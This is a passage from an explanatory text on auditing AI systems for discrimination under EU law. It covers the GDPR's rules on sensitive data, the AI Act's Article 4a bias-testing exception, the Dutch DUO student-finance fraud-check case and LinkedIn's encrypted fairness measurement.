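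### Fewer numbers, but still a named ground

European claimants often need less statistical evidence than American ones, particularly when the effect of a rule is obvious. The difference is one of degree, since Dianne Rawlinson won in *Dothard* without data on applicants. But an American claimant who reaches trial will normally have to quantify the disparity, while Nikolova could make her case without any population figures. American claimants also have better public data. The US census publishes racial figures for individual blocks, while several European countries collect no official statistics on ethnicity.

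A claimant in either system must name a protected ground. The Bulgarian equality commission first decided in Nikolova's favour in 2010, but a higher court annulled the decision, partly because the commission had not identified the group it was comparing her with. The EU directives protect only the grounds they list. In *Kaltoft* (2014), the Court of Justice held that EU law contains no general ban on discrimination against obese workers, although obesity can sometimes amount to a disability. A model that treats people badly because they use an old phone breaks no discrimination law unless someone can connect the phone to age, ethnicity or another listed ground.

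The need to treat each ground separately can also hide a disparity. Suppose a hiring model assesses 100 people in each of four groups and selects 30 majority men, 50 majority women, 50 minority men and 30 minority women. The totals are 80 men and 80 women, and 80 majority and 80 minority candidates, so neither comparison shows a gap. Yet the model selected 30% of minority women, compared with 50% of minority men and 50% of majority women. In *Parris* (2016), a case about age and sexual orientation, the Court of Justice held that two grounds together cannot create discrimination if neither does so alone. A 2023 directive recognises combinations of sex with other grounds, but only in disputes about pay. An audit under New York City's law would show this gap, but in the EU a minority woman whom the model rejected would have difficulty basing a claim on the same figures.

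## Sensitive data under the GDPR and Article 4a of the AI Act

A European claimant can sometimes win without ethnicity data, but an organisation testing its own AI system for ethnic bias usually needs it. The organisation may process that data only under an exception to Article 9 of the GDPR. Since the summer of 2026, Article 4a of the AI Act has provided one for detecting and correcting bias. It is available to providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market or into service under their own name, and to deployers, which use them.

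Article 9 covers disability, which usually counts as health data, but not sex or age. To check how a hiring model treats minority women, an employer would need an exception for the ethnicity data but not for the data on sex.

### When an estimate counts as sensitive data

Many methods in earlier sections infer ethnicity instead of recording it. Article 9 of the GDPR applies to data "revealing" ethnic origin, and the Court of Justice has interpreted such wording broadly enough to cover most inferences.

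Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner. An ethics commission published the declarations online. Readers can usually deduce a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name, and the Court held that this was enough to bring the publication under Article 9.

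In *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21, 2023), the Court considered the data that Facebook collects about users' visits to other websites, such as dating sites. It held that Article 9 applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company meant to obtain it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, the prohibition covers the whole set.

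In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), the Court held that customers' orders for non-prescription medicines, which a German pharmacist sold through Amazon, were health data even though the medicine was only probably for the customer. The Court's advocate general had thought the link to the customer's own health too uncertain, because customers may buy medicine for someone else.

Suppose an auditor estimates from a name and address that a job applicant has a 73% probability of belonging to an ethnic minority, as in the earlier BISG example. After these rulings, that estimate is almost certainly special-category data. Under *Lindenapotheke*, 73% is not too uncertain to count, and under *Meta Platforms*, the estimate counts even if the applicant actually belongs to the majority. Unlike the pharmacist, the auditor is also trying to infer the sensitive trait.

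Low probabilities are harder to classify as sensitive data. If a minority makes up 10% of the population, a 10% estimate for a particular applicant reveals nothing about that person. The Court has not set a threshold, but one would be of little help to an auditor, because a file of estimates will contain some high ones and *Meta Platforms* extends the prohibition to the whole file.

A larger problem is whether names and addresses are themselves sensitive data. Most surnames carry some information about origin, and if that were enough, a business would need an Article 9 exception just to keep a customer list. Verfassungsblog (2025) notes that it is hard to decide what can "reveal" sensitive data when AI can make almost anything relevant. A court would probably draw the line where someone starts using the names to infer origin, but that line is not secure, because the Court said in *Meta Platforms*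 that the company's aim does not matter.

The Court held in *Jyske Finans* that country of birth alone cannot establish ethnic origin in a discrimination case, but it may still reveal ethnic origin with enough probability to fall under Article 9. A lender might then need an Article 9 exception to test its model with country-of-birth data.

### The attempt to narrow the definition

A European Commission draft leaked in November 2025 would have undone much of this case law. According to Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package*, Article 9 would have protected only data that directly reveal a sensitive trait. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* says that traits derived through profiling would have lost their protection. An estimate of ethnicity based on a surname would probably have fallen outside Article 9, which would have helped auditors as much as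 companies that wanted to infer ethnicity in order to exclude people.

The Commission dropped the idea from the package it published on 19 November 2025 (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*). Anu Talus, chair of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data-protection authorities, was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

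The rest of that package, often called the Data Omnibus, is not yet law. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Inferred ethnicity will remain special-category data unless the negotiators change Article 9's definition.

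### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

Article 10(5) of the 2024 AI Act already contained a narrower exception, which let providers of high-risk AI systems process special-category data to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assess borrowers or help decide who receives public benefits. The exception did not cover the employers and banks that used these systems, or anyone whose system was not high-risk. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a.

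| Who may use the data | Provision | Duty under Article 10 to check for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Article 4a(1) | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Article 4a(2) | None |
| Provider or deployer of any other AI system or model | Article 4a(2) | None |

Paragraph 2 states that it creates no obligation to look for bias. It also allows the data to be used only where the bias is likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. A bank could use Article 4a to test a fraud filter that freezes accounts, but a streaming service probably could not use it to check whether its music recommendations suit different ethnic groups.

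Both paragraphs require strict necessity, meaning that an organisation may use sensitive data only where it cannot detect and correct the bias effectively with other data. The Commission had proposed a looser standard. According to *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), its draft required processing by high-risk providers to be "necessary" and processing by everyone else to be "necessary and proportionate". The EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, asked for strict necessity throughout, and Parliament and the Council agreed.

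### A recruiter's test, condition by condition

For example, a recruitment agency in Antwerp might use a vendor's model to score CVs. About 6,000 people apply each year, a tenth of them of Moroccan origin, and staff suspect the model rejects this group too often. The agency is the deployer of a high-risk system, so it relies on Article 4a(2) and must meet all six conditions in Article 4a(1).

Under condition (a), the agency must be unable to detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It could invent pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. That would show whether the model reacts to Moroccan names, but not whether it scores applicants lower for degrees from Moroccan universities, which real applicants of Moroccan origin are more likely to have. It could generate artificial applicants from real applicants' data, but the link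 between ethnicity and CV would be realistic only if the original data contained ethnicity. Anonymised data have the same problem, because someone has to connect each applicant's ethnicity to the model's decision before removing the identities. If a national statistical office can do that and return only totals, the agency may have to try that first. It should also consider network measures that use no groups.

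Strict necessity also limits how many people the agency may include. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between selection rates of 20% and 30%, at the usual 5% significance level. If a tenth of applicants are of Moroccan origin, it needs data on about 1,700 people, including about 170 from that group. Recording the ethnicity of all 6,000 would be hard to justify. But a test on 200 people would include only about 20 from the group and would probably miss the difference, so the agency would have collected sensitive data for nothing.

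Condition (b) requires technical limits on re-use and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation. The agency could give each applicant a random code and store the key elsewhere. To compare selection rates, its analysts need only the code, the applicant's origin and the model's decision. To find the cause of a gap, they must add details from the CVs, which is riskier for applicants because a colleague might easily recognise, for example, the only dental technician from Tétouan who speaks Finnish.

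To satisfy condition (c), the agency must control and document access and bind the people with access to confidentiality. It might give access only to two analysts who take no part in hiring, and log each time they open the file. In a later dispute, the agency could then also show that the staff who rejected an applicant had never seen the applicant's answer about ethnicity.

Condition (d) forbids the agency to let other parties, including the vendor, receive or see the sensitive data, so the agency cannot send the vendor the labelled file and ask it to repair the model. The agency can tell the vendor the selection rates for each group. If the vendor needs more than that to find the fault, it could send the agency several candidate models to test.

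Suppose the analysts find that the model selected 34 of 170 applicants of Moroccan origin (20%) and 459 of 1,530 other applicants (30%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.67, and the gap is about 2.7 times its standard error. The vendor supplies a revised model, and the gap closes when the analysts run it on the same CVs. The agency must now delete the ethnicity data, because condition (e) requires deletion once the agency has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. If the test had found no bias, only the retention period would have set a deadline, so the agency needs to fix that period at the start.

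Deletion makes repeated monitoring awkward, because the agency has to collect the data again if the vendor changes the model again a year later. The agency can keep totals that identify nobody, and under *Seymour-Smith* a gap that persists from year to year could matter in court. But after deletion it cannot recheck the old figures if a claimant disputes them.

Finally, condition (f) requires the agency to record why it needed special-category data and why other data would not do. It would be sensible to write this record before collecting any data, and to include the reasons for rejecting invented CVs and the calculation behind the figure of 1,700. Article 4a does not require the agency to publish the record or to notify a regulator of the test.

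### Whether an outside auditor may see the data

New York City requires independent audits of hiring tools, but condition (d) may prevent a European employer from giving an independent auditor the sensitive data. It forbids transmitting or transferring the data to "other parties", or giving them access in any other way. Read literally, this bars an auditing firm's staff from even looking at the file on the employer's screen.

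One can reasonably argue for a less strict reading. The GDPR distinguishes third parties from processors, firms that handle data on an organisation's behalf and under its instructions. If "other parties" means the same as "third parties", an employer could hire an auditor as its processor. Condition (c) also refers to "authorised persons", not employees. And read literally, the ban would probably stop an employer from storing the data with an ordinary cloud company, which would be a strange result in a law that requires state-of-the-art security.

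The stricter reading also has support. Lawmakers knew the GDPR's term "third party" and used different words. Exceptions to Article 9 are supposed to be narrow, and the ban would do little if an employer could avoid it with a contract. The softer reading seems somewhat better because an independent check protects applicants too, but no court has adopted it, and an employer relying on it takes a real risk.

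The employer can avoid that risk if the auditor writes the test and the employer runs it on its own computers, sending the auditor only the totals. This protects the data well, though the auditor has to trust that the employer ran the right program on the right file.

Article 4a authorises only providers and deployers, so a university or campaign group that tests someone else's system without the employer's instructions needs a different exception, such as the applicants' explicit consent or the GDPR's rules on research. An arrangement like Airbnb's Project Lighthouse, in which an outside partner assigns race labels to guests, would also be hard to fit within condition (d).

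### Whether a rough estimate is an effective alternative

If estimates of ethnicity based on names and addresses are themselves special-category data, as *Lindenapotheke* suggests, an employer cannot satisfy condition (a) by using them instead of asking applicants. The estimates would also have to meet all six conditions.

Strict necessity may still affect the choice between asking and estimating. Estimates cover people who would not answer a questionnaire, and they spare applicants an intrusive question. But they are less accurate, particularly in Europe, where most countries have nothing like the US census tables of surnames by race. An inaccurate method also needs more people. Suppose that two groups are the same size and the employer puts a share *m* of each into the wrong group, regardless of the model's decision. Then

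measured gap = (1 − 2*m*) × true gap

In the first section's hiring example, *m* was 0.3, so a gap of 20 percentage points shrank to 8. To measure the smaller gap with the same relative precision, the employer needs 1 ÷ (1 − 2*m*)² times as many people, or about six times as many. A method that seems to protect each applicant's privacy better can therefore involve far more applicants.

It is unclear whether data that reveal nobody's ethnicity, such as the ethnic make-up of each district, would be an effective alternative, because Article 4a does not state how accurate an alternative must be. Hardly anyone could use sensitive data if an alternative only had to give a hint of bias, but condition (a) would exclude nothing if any loss of accuracy made an alternative ineffective. A sensible test would be whether the alternative can reliably detect a disparity large enough to matter in a discrimination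 claim.

On that test, the answer depends on the system. District figures were enough in *CHEZ*, but they could miss the whole disparity in a CV model that treats people in the same district differently. A large gap between districts might justify asking the vendor to fix the model without collecting any sensitive data, but the absence of a gap would show very little. The agency in Antwerp could therefore start with district figures and collect sensitive data only if they are inconclusive. Even if the figures do reveal a gap, the agency may need sensitive data to correct the bias, since the gap does not show which part of the model causes it.

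The Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, they will cover bias detection and include concrete examples. Organisations most need to know whether auditors may see the data and how accurate an alternative must be.

### Article 4a as a legal basis

Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR allows the use of special-category data for reasons of substantial public interest, but only on the basis of EU or national law that is proportionate and contains suitable safeguards. Article 4a almost certainly meets this requirement. The preamble to the 2026 regulation calls bias detection and correction a substantial public interest, describes Article 4a as a legal basis, and says its safeguards ensure compliance with Article 9(2)(g). The EDPB and EDPS read Article 4a the same way. The preamble is not binding, and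 the Court of Justice could still examine whether Article 4a is proportionate, but an organisation that meets the article's conditions should not need a separate national law.

A deployer that processes sensitive data under Article 4a still needs a lawful ground under Article 6 of the GDPR, which applies to all personal data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which deal with online platforms, treat the Article 6 ground and the Article 9 exception as separate requirements. Compliance with a legal obligation is one possible ground, but a deployer cannot easily use it because Article 4a(2) expressly creates no obligation. A company would more likely rely on its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against the applicants' interests. A public authority would more likely rely on its public task. Applicants have a right to object under either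 ground, and the bias test becomes less reliable if many people from one group do so.

The other GDPR rules apply too. The agency in Antwerp must tell applicants what it is doing, and a large test will normally require a formal assessment of the risks to them. Breaches of Article 9 can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while a deployer that never tests does not breach Article 4a. This gives a cautious organisation a reason not to test, as *Ricci* does in the United States.

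### Permission now, duty later

Providers can already use Article 4a, although the duties it is meant to help them meet do not yet apply. The 2026 regulation postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Those duties include Article 10(2)(f) and (g), which require providers to examine their data for bias and take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate it.

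According to the preamble, providers should be able to start this processing in preparation, before those two provisions apply. This answers a possible objection that paragraph 1 allows only what is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in accordance with the provisions, and that nothing is necessary to comply with a rule that is not in force. But until the duties apply, a provider cannot cite them as the legal obligation that justifies its processing under Article 6 of the GDPR.

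A second oddity is that Article 2(8) still excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a system goes on the market, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows. Read literally, this would remove Article 4a's permission at the stage when a provider can most easily fix a biased model. But Article 10 governs the data that providers use to develop high-risk systems, so Parliament and the Council cannot sensibly have meant to exclude development from Article 4a.

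Some systems may never become subject to the duty. If a provider puts a CV-scoring model on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. The provider can keep selling new copies of the same model. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), published by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, with eight partner organisations, objects that this encourages companies to release systems before the deadline. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

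The delay does not suspend discrimination law, which applies to a model whether or not anyone has tested it.

### The dispute over wider access

The Commission's proposal, as circulated by the Council of the EU, presented the extension as a way to make it easier to comply with data-protection law. A stronger argument for it is that Article 10(5) did not cover many of the organisations that can cause bias. A vendor may test its model carefully and still not know what happens when a customer sets a high pass mark or chooses which criteria count, as the landlords did with CrimSAFE. The preamble to the 2026 regulation also mentions tools outside the high-risk category, such as those that score applications for public permits and licences.

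The data-protection authorities accepted this in principle. They reasoned that undetected bias may harm more people than the test does, and that no list of high-risk systems can be complete. They wanted the law to allow testing of other systems only where the likely harm is serious enough. The final text partly does this, since it specifies the relevant kinds of harm but sets no minimum level of seriousness.

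Disability groups objected that Article 4a does not require consent. *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal*, from the European Disability Forum, argues that the new rule puts the public interest in finding bias above a person's right to refuse. This objection is weaker when an employer asks applicants about a disability, because Article 4a does not oblige them to answer. It is much stronger when the organisation already holds the information, as a benefits agency holds medical files, or infers it without asking. A consent rule would protect people in those cases, but it would make measurements of bias less reliable, because people who have experienced discrimination may be the least willing to trust an employer with their data.

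EDF also warns of "unpaid data extraction". Its examples are sign-language systems, which need recordings of people's faces and movements, and speech recognition for people with atypical speech. Article 4a covers correction as well as detection, so a company might retrain a product on such recordings and call this bias correction. It would then have to delete the recordings, but it could keep the improved product. The strict necessity requirement should rule out ordinary product development, though this will often be hard to distinguish from bias correction. More than 80 organisations and experts, including children's-rights groups, asked lawmakers to exclude children's data from Article 4a, but the final text does not.

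EDRi doubts the safeguards, arguing that pseudonymisation is weak protection for detailed data because advanced AI tools can work out whom the records describe. That is a good reason to keep the file to three columns, as the agency in Antwerp did at first, and to treat the later search for causes as the more dangerous stage. EDRi also objects to the breadth of the permission, as does *AI Omnibus*, from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). ECNL considers it incompatible with data minimisation, the GDPR principle that organisations should use no more personal data than they need.

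Condition (a) and strict necessity do apply that principle to every test, but they limit each organisation separately. If a thousand recruiters each lawfully tested 1,700 applicants, together they would hold records of the ethnicity of up to 1.7 million people, and no regulator would have to approve the total. Equality bodies and national human-rights institutions have similarly warned that the change could normalise large-scale collection of sensitive data. EDRi (2026) adds that the Data Omnibus would let sensitive data remain in AI systems where removing them would be disproportionate, which would weaken the principle further.

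The critics' strongest objection is about oversight. Each organisation decides for itself whether it has a bias problem serious enough to justify using the data, and records its own reasons. Data-protection authorities can inspect those reasons and impose fines, but only if they learn that the test exists. Most of the AI Act's other requirements do not apply to systems that are not high-risk, so regulators have fewer documents to work from in those cases. Requiring organisations to notify the authority before starting would have met much of this objection with little extra work.

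The UK kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Schedule 1 to its Data Protection Act 2018 allows organisations to process data on ethnicity, religion or belief, health and sexual orientation where necessary to monitor equality of opportunity or treatment. This condition is not limited to AI, and it does not ban sharing the data with an auditor or expressly require organisations to try synthetic or anonymised data first. However, it does not cover processing that is used to make decisions about particular individuals or is likely to cause substantial damage or distress. Individuals also have more say than in the EU, because organisations must stop using a person's data under this condition if that person objects in writing.

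## Aggregated statistics and protected computation

An organisation can measure a disparity without seeing anyone's ethnicity if someone else links ethnicity data to its decisions and returns only totals. A national statistics office can do this with official records, and the Dutch government used one to investigate a fraud check on students. Alternatively, two parties can calculate the totals from encrypted data, as LinkedIn does in the United States. Neither method leaves the organisation with a file of sensitive data, but both still require someone to process information about individuals' ethnicity, which needs a legal ground in the EU.

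### The Dutch student-finance check

DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. Ministerie van OCW's *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*, a letter from the education minister to parliament, explains how DUO looked for fraud between 2012 and June 2023. A risk profile gave each student points based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. DUO staff then chose whom to investigate from the resulting list. Contractors visited those students' addresses, and if DUO concluded that a student was not living there, it reclaimed the money and sometimes imposed a fine.

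DUO had no data on ethnicity. According to Algorithm Audit, a foundation that DUO hired to investigate, journalists reported in 2023 that 367 of 376 students whose lawyers were fighting DUO's decisions had a migration background. That figure covered only students who had found a lawyer, not everyone DUO had checked. The consultancy PwC then compared neighbourhoods and found it plausible that DUO had checked students in areas with many residents of migrant background more often than the risk profile would predict. On that basis the minister concluded on 1 March 2024 that the process had discriminated indirectly, and apologised.

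The neighbourhood data could not show how large the disparity was. To measure it, DUO sent its records to Statistics Netherlands (CBS), which matched them with the countries where the students and their parents were born. According to Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), CBS returned only totals. They covered more than 300,000 students over several years, including 248,650 who received the grant in February 2014. CBS rounded the totals to the nearest ten and gave none for groups of ten or fewer.

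Algorithm Audit compared students of Dutch origin with students who were born outside Europe or had a parent born there.

| Outcome in 2014 | Non-European rate ÷ Dutch rate |
|---|---|
| High risk score | 2.0 |
| Selected for a home visit | 6.2 |
| Visited, but no misuse found | 3.0 |

The figure of 6.2 partly reflects the risk score, because staff worked through the list in order of score. But even among students the profile rated high risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected as those of Dutch origin. Manual selection therefore greatly widened the disparity, an effect that an audit of the algorithm alone would have missed. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice among individual officials, and suggested that their instructions, which excluded student houses from visits, might be part of the cause.

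The totals also showed which inputs had caused the disparity in risk scores. Students with a non-European background made up 63.3% of those at the lowest vocational levels, which earned more risk points, but only 13.2% of university students. They were also more likely to live close to their parents. Age reduced the disparity, because the profile gave younger students more points and students with a non-European background tended to be older. CBS could tabulate every combination of inputs because there were only 180, but it could not do the same for a hiring model with hundreds of inputs.

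DUO might have defended itself with misuse rates calculated from the same totals. In 2014 it found misuse in about 60% of visits to students with a non-European background and about 17% of visits to other students. But Algorithm Audit could not check whether the visits were biased, and DUO's random samples were too small to compare misuse between the groups. The samples did show that age and type of education were poor predictors of misuse, while distance had some predictive value for certain students in higher education. Under the European test of justification, an employer or agency must show that its criteria work, even if its aim is legitimate.

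### Refunds and compensation

In October 2024 a court in Overijssel ruled that DUO could not use the evidence from one student's home visit, because DUO had selected the student through a discriminatory process. The next month the minister decided to reverse every fine and repayment order from 2012 to June 2023. The decision affected about 10,000 students and would cost €47 million, plus €14 million in administration. The Dutch data-protection authority also found that the algorithm discriminated, and Computable reports that the authority considered DUO's processing of personal data unlawful for that reason.

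In April 2026 the government accepted liability for damages as well. According to Ministerie van OCW's *Studiefinanciering* (2026), it will offer €500 to each of about 12,000 students it visited but did not penalise, and €2,000 plus interest to each of the 10,000 it penalised. It expects to spend about €80 million, half of it on administration, and to finish in 2030.

The government is paying students of every background, including some who misused the grant. Totals cannot identify which students DUO would have left alone under a fair process, and the government regards all the evidence from the visits as unlawfully obtained. Boomsma (2026) questioned the €2,000 payments in a parliamentary motion, *Motie van het lid Boomsma*. But the government avoided a difficulty that arose in the Ally settlement, where US regulators had to estimate borrowers' race to decide whom to compensate.

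DUO has selected students at random since June 2023 and is preparing a new risk model. Ministerie van OCW's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026) reports a shortage of clean data to validate it. Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports that a state commission on discrimination has advised the government to stop profiling people in public services altogether.

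### LinkedIn's encrypted computation

LinkedIn knows the race or ethnicity of only about 6% of its US members, from a voluntary survey, and estimates the rest with BISG. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how two LinkedIn teams measure disparities without either seeing a member's identity, race estimate and outcome together. The testing team calculates the race probabilities, and the product team runs the AI system under test.

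| Step | Testing team can read | Product team can read |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The testing team estimates race | Member IDs and race probabilities | Member IDs and outcomes |
| 2. It encrypts its table, sends it to the product team and deletes the readable copy | No member data | Member IDs and outcomes |
| 3. The product team encrypts those IDs again, shuffles the rows and returns them with its own encrypted table | No member data | Member IDs and outcomes |
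| 4. The testing team encrypts the product team's IDs again, matches the two tables and deletes the IDs | No member data | Member IDs and outcomes |
| 5. It decrypts the race probabilities and calculates encrypted totals | Race probabilities without IDs | Member IDs and outcomes |
| 6. The product team decrypts the totals | Race probabilities without IDs, until deletion | Member IDs, outcomes and the result for each group |

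Step 4 works because an ID encrypted by both the testing team and the product team comes out the same whichever team encrypts it first. The testing team can therefore match the rows without reading the IDs.

Step 5 relies on homomorphic encryption, which lets someone add encrypted numbers, or multiply them by known ones, without decrypting them. Suppose three members have probabilities of 0.73, 0.20 and 0.90 of being Black, and the system gave the first and third a useful recommendation. The weighted number of useful recommendations is 0.73 + 0.90 = 1.63, out of a weighted total of 1.83 members, so the estimated rate for Black members is 89%. The testing team calculates both sums in encrypted form and multiplies them by the same random number, say 500. The product team decrypts the results, 815 and 915, and divides them, which gives the same 89% without revealing the original sums.

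LinkedIn also protects the survey answers with differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about one person from the data. In LinkedIn's version, no output may be more than e^ε times as likely for one true answer as for another, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. LinkedIn sets ε at 4.5, so it keeps each answer with a probability of 94.74% and otherwise replaces it at random with one of the other five categories. Suppose 1,000 members answer the survey and 20 of them are Native American. On average, 19 of those 20 answers stay the same, but the procedure also moves about 10 of the other 980 members into the category. The altered data then list about 29 members as Native American, about a third of them incorrectly. If 600 of the 1,000 members were white, the count of white members would change by less than 5%.

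An ε of 4.5 is weak protection by itself. An altered answer of "Black" is about 90 times as likely to come from a Black member as from a member of any other given group. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that the value is high and rely mainly on the encryption, data deletion and internal approval rules for protection.

Meta's advertising system adds noise to the final totals, but LinkedIn does not. Noise on totals affects small groups most. An error of three people hardly matters if a system selected 1,200 of 4,000, but if it selected 12 of 40, the same error could change the measured rate from 30% to 22.5% or 37.5%.

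### What LinkedIn found

Osoba and colleagues tested two systems. They found no sign that the first, which ranks members, placed Black, Hispanic and Native American members, taken together, too low in the top six positions. In the second, which recommends items to members, recommendation quality did not differ significantly among six racial groups.

These results are weak evidence of equal treatment. The encrypted calculation gives the same answer as ordinary weighting by BISG probabilities, so it misses differences between people who share a surname and an area. Osoba and colleagues checked the encryption on artificial data in which they had made race independent of outcomes. They recovered the correct values to within 0.0003, which shows that the arithmetic is right but not that the race estimates are good enough.

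LinkedIn's threshold for finding bias is also high. It reports a disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals do not overlap, but intervals can overlap even when a difference is statistically significant. If two groups' averages differ by 3 points and each has a standard error of 1 point, their 95% intervals overlap, although the gap is 2.1 times its own standard error and so significant at the 5% level. The intervals also do not account for any error in BISG.

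In the recommendation test, every racial group scored below 80% of the average for the full test data. That would be impossible if the groups together made up everyone in the full data. Osoba and colleagues think this probably happened because the race test excluded members outside the United States and in certain states with their own privacy laws. The comparison between groups may still be valid for the members it covered, but it provides little evidence about those it excluded.

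### Whether the totals are anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, meaning information from which nobody can identify a person by any means reasonably likely to be used. Most of the totals that CBS gave DUO probably meet this standard, but a minimum group size does not guarantee it. DUO knows which students belong to each combination of education, age and distance. If a table showed that all 30 students in one combination had a non-European background, DUO would learn the background of each of them. A statistics office therefore has to check for groups whose members all share the same characteristic, as well as for small groups. It must also check whether someone could isolate a few people by subtracting one table from another.

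Anonymous statistics can become sensitive data again when they are applied to individuals. In 2014, 65.8% of students aged 23 or 24 at the lowest vocational levels had a non-European background. If DUO attached that percentage to a student's file, it would be estimating the student's origin much as BISG does, and after *Lindenapotheke* the estimate would almost certainly be special-category data.

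Data about individuals are harder to anonymise than totals. CBS lets approved researchers use files on individual students, with names and other direct identifiers removed. CBS described such data as anonymised in an earlier version of its *Documentatie studiebeursjaarbedragtab*, but calls them pseudonymised in a later version. The GDPR usually still applies to pseudonymised data. However, the Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* (2025) that such data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone, even though they remain personal data for the organisation that holds the key.

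That ruling would not help a company that copied LinkedIn's system in Europe. Both teams belong to one company, which is legally responsible for what each does. In step 1 the testing team holds race estimates beside member IDs, so the company is processing special-category data even if its product team never sees the estimates. It would need an exception such as Article 4a, although the encryption and rapid deletion would help it meet that article's security conditions.

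### Who may link the records

When CBS matched DUO's decisions to countries of birth, it almost certainly processed special-category data too. Article 9(2)(j) of the GDPR permits this for statistical purposes if EU or national law provides for it with suitable safeguards. Dutch law allows CBS to use government registers for statistics and forbids it to release information that identifies individuals. DUO could send its records because the GDPR treats statistical use as compatible with the purpose for which data was first collected, provided the same safeguards are in place.

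Private employers will find this route harder. Since July 2020 CBS has had specific rules for extra statistical work for public bodies and others, so an employer has no automatic right to the service. The *Jaarverslag 2022* states that CBS publishes all its statistics for everyone at the same time, whoever paid for them. CBS might therefore publish evidence against a company that commissioned a bias test. This would benefit applicants, but few companies will volunteer. Employers also tend to hold names and addresses rather than the national identification numbers that make linkage reliable.

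Whether this route is open also affects whether collecting applicants' ethnicity is strictly necessary under Article 4a. An employer would struggle to justify collecting it if a statistics office would do the linkage in time and in enough detail. If the office refuses, or can release only figures too coarse to find the fault, the employer can record that in its file as a good reason for collecting the data itself.

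An employer and an outside body, such as a university that holds ethnicity records, could also use encryption to combine their data. The university would need its own legal ground for holding the records. If the employer held the ethnicity data instead, Article 4a's ban on transmitting them to other parties might apply even to an encrypted copy. *EDPS v SRB* supports the argument that data the recipient cannot read are not personal data for that recipient, but the ban applies to the sender, so it remains unclear whether it covers encrypted copies.

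In the United States, the main legal risk arises in later litigation. LinkedIn deletes all member-level data after each test, so a claimant could not re-examine the estimates. In East Ramapo, by contrast, the school district could rerun the expert's code on the same voters. A company that relies on an encrypted test in court should be able to let the other side rerun it on the same data. Once the company expects a lawsuit, it may also have to keep relevant data that it would normally delete.

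### Small groups and imperfect records

Rounding that was harmless for DUO could badly distort a smaller employer's test. Suppose a hiring model selects 300 of 1,000 majority applicants. If it also selects 14 of 60 minority applicants, the true ratio of selection rates is 0.78, but rounding 14 down to 10 gives 0.56. If it selects 16, the true ratio is 0.89, but rounding up to 20 gives 1.11. With rounding, two more selections make the model appear to favour minority applicants instead of severely disadvantaging them. The statistics office could avoid this by calculating the ratio before rounding and releasing only the ratio and its margin of error.

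Missing records can hide a disparity in a large population too. In 2019, students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high risk score. The profile could not score students whose parents' address was unknown to DUO, and many of the unscored students were migrants from outside Europe. Based on the published totals, among students with a score, those with a non-European background were about 1.4 times as likely as all others to be rated high risk. They were also 3.6 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be selected for a visit that year, which mattered more to them than the score.

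Official categories may not match the group that suffers discrimination. CBS does not record grandparents' birthplaces, so a student whose grandparents came from Morocco counts as Dutch if both parents were born in the Netherlands. If DUO also selected such students more often, the rate for students of Dutch origin was too high and the true disparity was larger than 6.2. LinkedIn's BISG tables have a similar problem with categories and are also outdated, because they come from the 2010 census. The federal government added a Middle Eastern or North African category in 2024, but LinkedIn's test cannot yet detect bias against that group.

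Errors in totals are also difficult to trace. Algorithm Audit gives 2,810 as the number of students selected for a check in 2014, but its figures for high, low and unknown risk add up to 3,180, a difference too large to be due to rounding. The disparity between groups is so wide that this error is unlikely to change the conclusion. If the disparity were smaller, a defendant would have good reason to demand that the statistics office repeat the linkage.

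## Measuring inequality through a social network

All the substitutes described so far depend on information about groups, from a census, a surname, a photograph or a government register. A social network might make this information unnecessary. If people of the same race tend to be friends and a hiring model rejects one race more often, the rejections will cluster among friends. An auditor could measure that clustering with only a list of friendships and the model's decisions.

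In *Group fairness without demographics using social networks*, Liu, Do and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into an index, which they call "group-free" because it never sorts people into groups. They developed it at Meta, which holds some of the world's largest friendship networks. The index can work well when friendships closely follow the attribute that matters. But friendships have many other causes, so the index can be high where there is no racial disparity, or low where there is one.

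### Why friends resemble each other

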